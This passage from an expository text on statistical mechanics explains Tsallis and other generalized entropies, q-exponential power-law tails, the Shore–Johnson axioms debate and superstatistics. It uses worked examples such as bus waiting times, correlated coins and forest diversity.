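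In *Quantifying Knowledge Production Efficiency with Thermodynamics*, Chumachenko and Buttliere (2025) apply Visser's two constraints to about 14,000 scientific concepts in about 450,000 physics and astronomy articles. For each concept, they count how many articles mention it once, twice and so on, and compare these counts with the maximum-entropy distribution that has the same averages of k and ln k. The difference in entropy between the observed and maximum-entropy distributions measures how much structure the averages miss, and they track it from 2000 to 2018 to see which concepts are stable and which are changing. They treat ln k as the "informational energy" of k mentions, but they calculate it from the same counts that the distribution describes, without measuring the time authors or readers spend.

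## Power laws from replacing Shannon's entropy

A fixed average logarithm and a fixed average cost both produce power laws by changing the constraint. We can instead keep the ordinary mean as the constraint and maximize something other than Shannon's entropy. The best-known replacement is the Tsallis entropy,

S = (Σ p(x)^q − 1)/(1 − q),

where q is a positive number that the user has to choose. Korbel traces the formula to information theory in the 1960s. The physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed it for physics in 1988, and it became the basis of a generalized statistical mechanics. As q approaches 1, it turns into Shannon's entropy.

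Tsallis entropy is also an average surprise, but the surprise of a state with probability p is (p^(q−1) − 1)/(1 − q) instead of −ln p. For a state with a probability of one in 10,000, Shannon's surprise is 9.2, while the Tsallis surprise is 198 with q = 1/2 and just under 1 with q = 2. Rare states therefore count for more when q is below 1, and maximizing the entropy gives them more probability.

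Tsallis entropy is nonadditive, which means that the entropy of two independent systems together isn't the sum of their separate entropies. With q = 1/2, one fair coin has an entropy of 0.828, but two have an entropy of 2 instead of 1.657.

### From a fixed mean to a power-law tail

The calculation follows the same steps as for Shannon's entropy. With multipliers α for the total probability and λ for the mean of f, setting the derivative with respect to p(x) to zero gives

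q p(x)^(q−1)/(1 − q) − α − λf(x) = 0.

With Shannon's entropy, ln p is a linear function of f. Here p^(q−1) is. If q is below 1, solving for p(x) gives

p(x) ∝ (1 + bf(x))^(−1/(1−q)), with b = λ/α.

When f(x) = x and x is large, the 1 is negligible and the distribution is close to a power law with exponent 1/(1 − q). *An entropic view of Pickands' theorem* (2008) proves that this distribution is the only solution for a positive quantity with a known mean when q is between 1/2 and 1. When q is 1/2 or less, the tail is so heavy that the mean is infinite.

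If the average wait for the bus is 10 minutes and q = 3/4, the exponent is 4 and b must be 1/20 to give the correct mean. The density is then (3/20)(1 + x/20)^(−4), and the chance of waiting longer than x minutes is (1 + x/20)^(−3).

| Chance of waiting more than | Shannon | Tsallis, q = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.050 | 0.064 |
| 100 minutes | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 minutes | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.000008 |

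If q is above 1, the same calculation gives a distribution that drops to zero at a finite value and has no tail. For the loaded die, q = 2 gives exactly the probabilities that rise in a straight line.

These distributions are called q-exponentials, after the function [1 + (1 − q)y]^(1/(1−q)), which becomes the ordinary exponential of y as q approaches 1. The bus distribution is a q-exponential with an index of 5/4, although the entropy had q = 3/4. The two numbers always add up to 2 when the constraint is on the ordinary mean.

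### Which average, and which q

Much of the literature avoids this mismatch by fixing a different average, the escort mean Σ p^q f / Σ p^q, which weights each value by p^q instead of p. Heavy tails now come from q above 1. The bus distribution is the solution for q = 5/4 with an escort mean of 6.7 minutes, though its ordinary mean is 10 minutes. To interpret a reported value of q, we therefore need to know which average the paper fixed.

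Tsallis gives a mathematical reason for using the escort mean in *Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shore and Johnson Axioms for Wide Classes* (Tsallis, 2015). The ordinary mean of a q-exponential is infinite when the index is 3/2 or more, and an infinite mean can't serve as a constraint. The escort mean is finite whenever the distribution exists, which requires an index below 2.

But the average of a sample approaches the ordinary mean, not the escort mean, and calculating an escort mean requires the probabilities we are trying to find. *A Comment on the Tsallis Maximum Entropy Principle* examines a related constraint that Tsallis used, with the weights p^q not divided by their sum. If we keep only the samples that satisfy this constraint, their frequencies don't in general approach the distribution that Tsallis's method predicts. The frequencies do approach the predicted distribution with Shannon's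 entropy and an ordinary mean, as the counting argument showed.

Theory sometimes predicts the value of q. For cold atoms held in a lattice of laser light, Tsallis reports that theory gives q = 1 + 44E/U for the distribution of velocities, where U is the depth of the lattice and E is the energy an atom gains by recoiling from one photon. If U is 440 times E, q should be 1.1. An experimenter can test the formula by changing the depth and checking whether the tail of the distribution changes as predicted.

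Tsallis concedes that q is often just fitted to the data, because calculating it requires exact knowledge of the microscopic dynamics. He compares this to astronomy, where Newton's laws give the elliptical form of an orbit but astronomers need observations to determine which ellipse it is. Pressé and colleagues ask why anyone who already has the full distribution, and can fit q to it, needs a maximum-entropy principle to choose a model. The comparison with orbits works for the cold atoms, where a theory accounts for the form of the distribution. City sizes and word counts usually have no such theory, so q is just another adjustable parameter.

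### Correlations between two coins

The criticism of Tsallis entropy by Pressé and colleagues rests on the Shore–Johnson axioms, in the strong reading that requires separately constrained systems to be independent. They work out which rule for joint probabilities would have to replace multiplication to justify Tsallis entropy. Since p^(q−1) is linear in the constrained quantities, it must be a sum of one term for each system. If we also require the rule to become ordinary multiplication at q = 1, the joint probability of states with separate probabilities u and v is

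p = (u^(q−1) + v^(q−1) − 1)^(1/(q−1)),

apart from a factor that makes the total one.

Suppose we have two bent coins and know only that each lands heads 80 percent of the time. With q = 1/2, u^(q−1) is 1.118 for heads and 2.236 for tails. For two tails the formula gives (2.236 + 2.236 − 1)^(−2) = 0.083, or 0.076 after rescaling. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.04.

| | Shannon | Formula, q = 1/2 | Direct maximum, q = 1/2 | Direct maximum, q = 2 |
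|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.659 | 0.600 |
| One of each | 0.320 | 0.329 | 0.281 | 0.400 |
| Both tails | 0.040 | 0.076 | 0.059 | 0 |
| First coin heads | 0.800 | 0.760 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

The formula doesn't quite solve our problem, because it changes each coin's chance of heads to 76 percent. The last two columns show the results of maximizing Tsallis entropy directly while keeping each coin's chance of heads at 80 percent. As with the dog owners who wear glasses, this introduces a correlation that the data don't support, positive for q = 1/2 and negative for q = 2.

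*Overcoming the Artificial Biases for the Nonadditive q-Entropy* (Oikonomou and Bagci, 2018) traces the problem to the averages. The axioms assume ordinary averages, and the paper argues that Tsallis entropy satisfies all four if we instead weight by p^q times a constant. This doesn't seem to work. Suppose we constrain two coins to have the same average number of tails, using the paper's average with q = 1/2. The square root of a joint state's probability then falls by equal steps as the number of tails increases. If the square roots for zero, one and two tails are proportional to 1, 0.7 and 0.4, then tails on one particular coin and heads on the other is 0.49 times as probable as two heads. Independence would make two tails 0.24 times as probable as two heads, but the method gives 0.16. The paper also shows that the usual escort mean violates the axioms, even when combined with Shannon's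 entropy.

### Tsallis's reply

Tsallis answers that the axioms were never meant for strongly correlated systems. In his view, they apply when the number of possible configurations, W, grows exponentially with the number of parts, as it does when the parts are independent. Shannon's entropy for equally probable configurations, ln W, then grows in proportion to the number of parts. He argues that thermodynamics requires this proportionality, called extensivity. If correlations make W grow only as the number of parts raised to a power ρ, ln W isn't extensive, but Tsallis entropy with q = 1 − 1/ρ is.

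Ferro and colleagues use a model of a row of bits, each 0 or 1, in which the value changes exactly twice from one end to the other, as in 0011111100. The number of possible arrangements, W, is 9,702 for 100 bits and 39,402 for 200, so it grows roughly as the square of the length. Doubling the row from 100 to 200 bits raises ln W only from 9.2 to 10.6, but it roughly doubles the Tsallis entropy with q = 1/2, from 195 to 395.

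Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2015) respond in *Reply to C. Tsallis' Comment on our "Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions"* that Tsallis has the logic backwards. We maximize an entropy to find the probabilities, and only then can we ask how the entropy of the result grows with size. Extensivity is therefore an outcome, not a reason for choosing the formula. They also deny that the axioms exclude strong correlations. In the Ising model of a magnet, neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way, and physicists get this correlation from Shannon's entropy by including it in the data that constrain the distribution. Correlations known in advance belong in the reference measure.

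The row of bits supports them, as the magnetic coins did earlier. With Shannon's entropy, all 9,702 permitted arrangements are equally probable, and neighbouring bits agree 98 percent of the time. Tsallis is right that independence is a poor assumption for a system we know to be correlated, but replacing the entropy is a crude way to drop that assumption. A single number, q, then determines the size and sign of the correlation between the coins, and q was chosen without using any information about them.

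Tsallis has a better argument against the alternative that Pressé and colleagues recommend, which is to keep Shannon's entropy and fix the average logarithm of x. If x can be any positive number, this gives a pure power of x, whose total weight is infinite for every exponent. Setting a minimum value for x fixes this. Tsallis also objects that we can always find constraints that make a given entropy produce a given distribution. This is the earlier objection to deriving a distribution from a suitably chosen constraint, and it counts equally against an entropy chosen to fit the data.

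### Entropies from counting

An alternative to Shannon's entropy would be easier to accept if it also came from counting. Hanel, Thurner and Gell-Mann (2014), in *How multiplicity determines entropy*, look for processes that produce such an entropy. When earlier outcomes change the probabilities of later ones, the probability of a set of frequencies is no longer the usual multiplicity times a simple product of probabilities. They split this probability into two other factors, one that depends only on the frequencies and one that contains the constraints, and define the entropy as the logarithm of the first, suitably scaled.

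In the factorials of the ordinary multiplicity, Hanel and colleagues replace each factor n with c^(n^ν), where c is above 1 and ν is positive. The logarithm of the new factorial is ln c times the sum of n^ν, which is about ln c × N^(1+ν)/(1 + ν). Putting this into the formula for the multiplicity gives

ln M ≈ ln c × N^(1+ν)/(1 + ν) × (1 − Σ pᵢ^(1+ν)),

which is a multiple of the Tsallis entropy with q = 1 + ν.

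Their example is a process with 50 numbered states that start equally probable. Each time a state occurs, all lower-numbered states become more probable. With c = 1.1 and ν = 0.25, a state that has occurred 16 times multiplies the weight of every state below it by 1.21. They simulated 150 sequences at each of several lengths up to 10,000 steps, and the average frequencies followed a q-exponential with the predicted exponent of 4. A second parameter, which they fitted, kept growing with sequence length, so the process never stabilizes.

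This q comes from the rules of the process, which answers the objection that q is always fitted. But M isn't really a count, because the process can produce any sequence of the 50 states, so the number of sequences with given frequencies is the same as for dice. Their probability is different, and Tsallis entropy appears because of how Hanel and colleagues divide that probability into two factors. They also chose the rule for the example and don't identify a real system that follows it.

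### Only downward steps

In a sample-space-reducing process, the history changes the count. An example is a ball on a staircase whose steps are numbered from 1 at the bottom to N at the top. From any step, the ball is equally likely to jump to each of the lower steps. When it reaches step 1, someone throws it back onto a random step to start a new run.

Every run visits step 1 exactly once and any other step at most once. If there are R runs and nᵢ of them visit step i, we can choose those runs in R!/(nᵢ!(R − nᵢ)!) ways. The order of steps within a run is fixed, so the multiplicity is the product of these numbers for all steps above the first. For example, two runs that together visit step 1 twice and steps 2 and 3 once each can happen in 2 × 2 = 4 ways: 3211, 3121, 2131 and 1321. Four dice rolls with the results 1, 1, 2 and 3 could come in 12 orders. Korbel derives the logarithm of this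 multiplicity for long sequences. It is a sum of entropies, one for each yes-or-no question of whether a run visits a given step.

At some point in each run, the ball lands on step i or lower for the first time. All i of these steps are equally likely, so it lands on step i with probability 1/i. If it lands lower, it can't come back up during that run. The ball therefore visits step 2 in half of the runs, step 3 in a third and so on, so each step's share of all visits is proportional to 1/i. With six steps, the shares are 0.408, 0.204, 0.136, 0.102, 0.082 and 0.068.

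This is Zipf's law, obtained without fixing an average logarithm. The 1/i comes from the probabilities of the jumps, which enter as a factor separate from the multiplicity. The new entropy doesn't produce it, because for a given total number of visits, the multiplicity alone is largest when all the steps above the first have equal shares. The argument about the first landing doesn't need entropy.

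The law can also hold when the jumps have unequal probabilities. If step i has weight qᵢ, the ball visits it in a fraction qᵢ/(q₁ + … + qᵢ) of the runs. With weights proportional to i, this fraction is 2/(i + 1), again roughly proportional to 1/i. *Extreme robustness of scaling in sample space reducing processes explains Zipf's law* (2016) describes Zipf's law as a "dominant attractor" for such processes. One exception is when each weight is twice the one below it. The fraction then approaches 1/2 for all high steps, and there is no power law.

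*Understanding Zipf's law of word frequencies through sample-space collapse in sentence formation* (2014) applies the idea to language, where each word in a sentence limits which words can follow. Here i is a word's rank, so the result is Zipf's law as linguists state it. The exact law requires every sentence to start with the same number of possible words. If some jumps ignore the limit on which words can follow, the exponent falls by the fraction of these free jumps, so 10 percent free jumps gives an exponent of 0.9. A language could therefore have an exponent below 1, but testing this explanation would require measuring the fraction of free jumps separately.

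### Shannon's entropy with an uncertain temperature

The tail of a q-exponential can also come from Shannon's entropy and an ordinary mean. Suppose buses run more often at some stops than at others. Where they arrive at a rate of β per minute, the maximum-entropy distribution of waiting times is exponential, and the chance of waiting longer than x minutes is exp(−βx). Someone who doesn't know which stop a passenger is at has to average this chance over the possible values of β.

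Let β have a gamma distribution, with density proportional to β^(c−1) exp(−β/b). Multiplying by exp(−βx) replaces 1/b with 1/b + x, and the integral over β is then proportional to (1/b + x)^(−c). Dividing by its value at x = 0 gives

average of exp(−βx) = (1 + bx)^(−c).

With c = 3 and b = 1/20, this is (1 + x/20)^(−3), the same distribution that Tsallis entropy gave for q = 3/4. Long waits come from stops with poor service. Across all stops, β averages 0.15, or one bus every 6.7 minutes, but among passengers who wait more than 100 minutes, it averages 0.025, or one bus every 40 minutes.

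In physics β is the inverse temperature. *What should a statistical mechanics satisfy to reflect nature?* credits Wilk and Wlodarczyk with noticing in 2000 that a gamma-distributed β gives a q-exponential. Here q is the average of β² divided by the square of the average of β. For the chance of waiting longer than x, this ratio is 4/3, which matches the exponent of 3. The ratio can't be below 1, and *Generalized entropy arising from a distribution of q-indices* notes that the method therefore seems to produce only q of 1 or more.

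Christian Beck and E. G. D. Cohen generalized the idea to other distributions of β in *Superstatistics*. They consider a particle moving through surroundings whose temperature varies slowly from place to place, so that the particle reaches equilibrium with each region before it moves on. *Generalized statistical mechanics for superstatistical systems* (2010) identifies the gamma, inverse gamma and log-normal distributions of β as the most important, of which only the gamma leads to Tsallis's formula.

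Vasconcelos, Salazar and Macêdo (2017), in *A maximum entropy approach to H-theory*, derive the gamma distribution of β by maximizing Shannon's entropy again, this time for β itself, with its mean and average logarithm fixed. Fixing the average logarithm is better justified here than it was for city sizes, although the justification does not apply to bus stops. They assume that the average thermodynamic entropy of the small system is fixed, and for many physical systems this entropy is a multiple of ln β plus a constant.

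Lavenda and Dunning-Davies, in *Qualms regarding "Superstatistics" by C. Beck and E. G. D. Cohen*, see "neither motivation nor need" for the new theory, because one of them had already derived the gamma distribution of β from Bayes' theorem. If β has a single unknown value, the calculation is the kind of hierarchical model that Brewer discussed. But a record of actual waits would have a heavy tail only if the stops really varied, not merely because a passenger was uncertain about one of them.

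### One distribution, several derivations

We now have several ways to derive the density (3/20)(1 + x/20)^(−4) for the bus.

| Entropy | What is fixed or assumed |
|---|---|
| Tsallis, q = 3/4 | ordinary mean of 10 minutes |
| Tsallis, q = 5/4 | escort mean of 6.7 minutes |
| Rényi, with either q | the same mean as for Tsallis |
| Shannon | average of ln(1 + x/20) equal to 1/3 |
| Shannon at each stop | arrival rates with a gamma distribution |

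Rényi entropy always gives the same results as Tsallis entropy. The fourth row uses a more complicated constraint, because it requires specifying the 20 as well as the average. *Quasi-power laws in multiparticle production processes* (2015) derives Tsallis's distribution for particle energies from such a constraint but says its physical meaning is unclear. The shared-cost model's distribution also has this shape for large communities.

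Korbel also lists systems in contact with a small heat bath, which can follow a q-exponential with a q that depends on the bath's heat capacity. Entropies other than Tsallis's also lead to power-law tails. Kaniadakis (2009), in *Maximum entropy principle and power-law tailed distributions*, finds a class of them with three adjustable parameters. More generally, any density that decreases steadily with x maximizes some entropy when the ordinary mean is fixed. To construct that entropy, we choose the function f so that its slope at p(x) is a linear function of x.

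We can't work out which row of the table is right from waiting times alone, however many we collect. Korbel concludes that the choice of an entropy shouldn't rest only on the shape of a distribution, but also on how the system's states are counted, its dynamics, its constraints or its thermodynamics. For the buses, it would help to know which stop each wait came from. If the waits at each stop are exponential and only the averages differ, there is no reason to replace Shannon's entropy.

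In physics, how a system changes can also be evidence for which entropy to use. Korbel shows that if probability flows out of a state at a rate proportional to the state's probability, thermodynamic consistency requires Shannon's entropy. If the rate depends on the probability in some other way, consistency requires a different entropy. Tsallis makes a similar point about equations for diffusion.

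### Two countries, two forest plots and some advice

Ferro and colleagues give two examples of systems that they think need the wider family of entropies. The economic example is a pair of countries separated by a trade barrier. For each country, we know the average amount of every good that it produces, consumes and uses to make other goods. Maximizing Shannon's entropy gives a distribution in which the two economies are independent. But the countries share the planet's resources, and a pandemic or a financial crash can affect both, so Ferro and colleagues recommend an entropy that allows correlations.

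The worry is reasonable, but as the coin example shows, choosing q doesn't specify how the two countries' production is related. A pandemic would tend to lower production in both, whereas competition for a scarce metal might raise it in one and lower it in the other. An economist who suspects a common shock can keep Shannon's entropy and either include the shock as a further variable or impose a correlation estimated from past data.

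The ecological example has two forest plots, with species entropies of 1.8 and 1.4. The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of species, or how many equally common species would give the same entropy. Ferro and colleagues add the two entropies and get about 25 effective species for the forest. If the plots have mutual information of 0.34, the number falls to 18 by their rounding, so assuming independence would exaggerate the forest's diversity.

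But these numbers count pairs of species, one from each plot, rather than species in the forest. The plots have about 6 and 4 effective species, which make roughly 25 pairs. Pooling the plots would give at most about 10 effective species, even if they had none in common. The 0.34 was also made up for illustration and doesn't come from a generalized entropy.

Ferro and colleagues' practical advice has four steps:

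1. Work out what the possible states of the system are.
2. Find how their number grows with the size of the system. If it grows exponentially, use Shannon's entropy. Otherwise use the wider family, and estimate q from the data.
3. Compare the results for different values of q.
4. Report the choice and the reasons for it, so that others can repeat the analysis.

To estimate q, they find the maximum-likelihood multiplier for each trial value of q, then keep the q with the highest likelihood. They warn that heavy-tailed data require large samples before the estimate stabilizes. The procedure also requires the individual observations, so it can't be used when only a few averages are known, which was the problem Jaynes set out to solve.

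They tested it on rows of 100 bits with four changes of value, where the number of arrangements grows as the fourth power of the length. They drew 1,000 values for the number of 1s from a power law, estimated q from them at 1.82, and took this as a sign that Shannon's entropy was the wrong one. Because the values came from a power law, the test shows that the procedure can detect a heavy tail, but not that the slow growth in the number of arrangements caused it.

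The same doubt applies to their rule that an estimate of q other than 1 signals a failure of strong independence. Given enough waiting times pooled from all the bus stops, the estimate of q would converge to 5/4 even if all the waits were independent and those at each stop were exponentially distributed.
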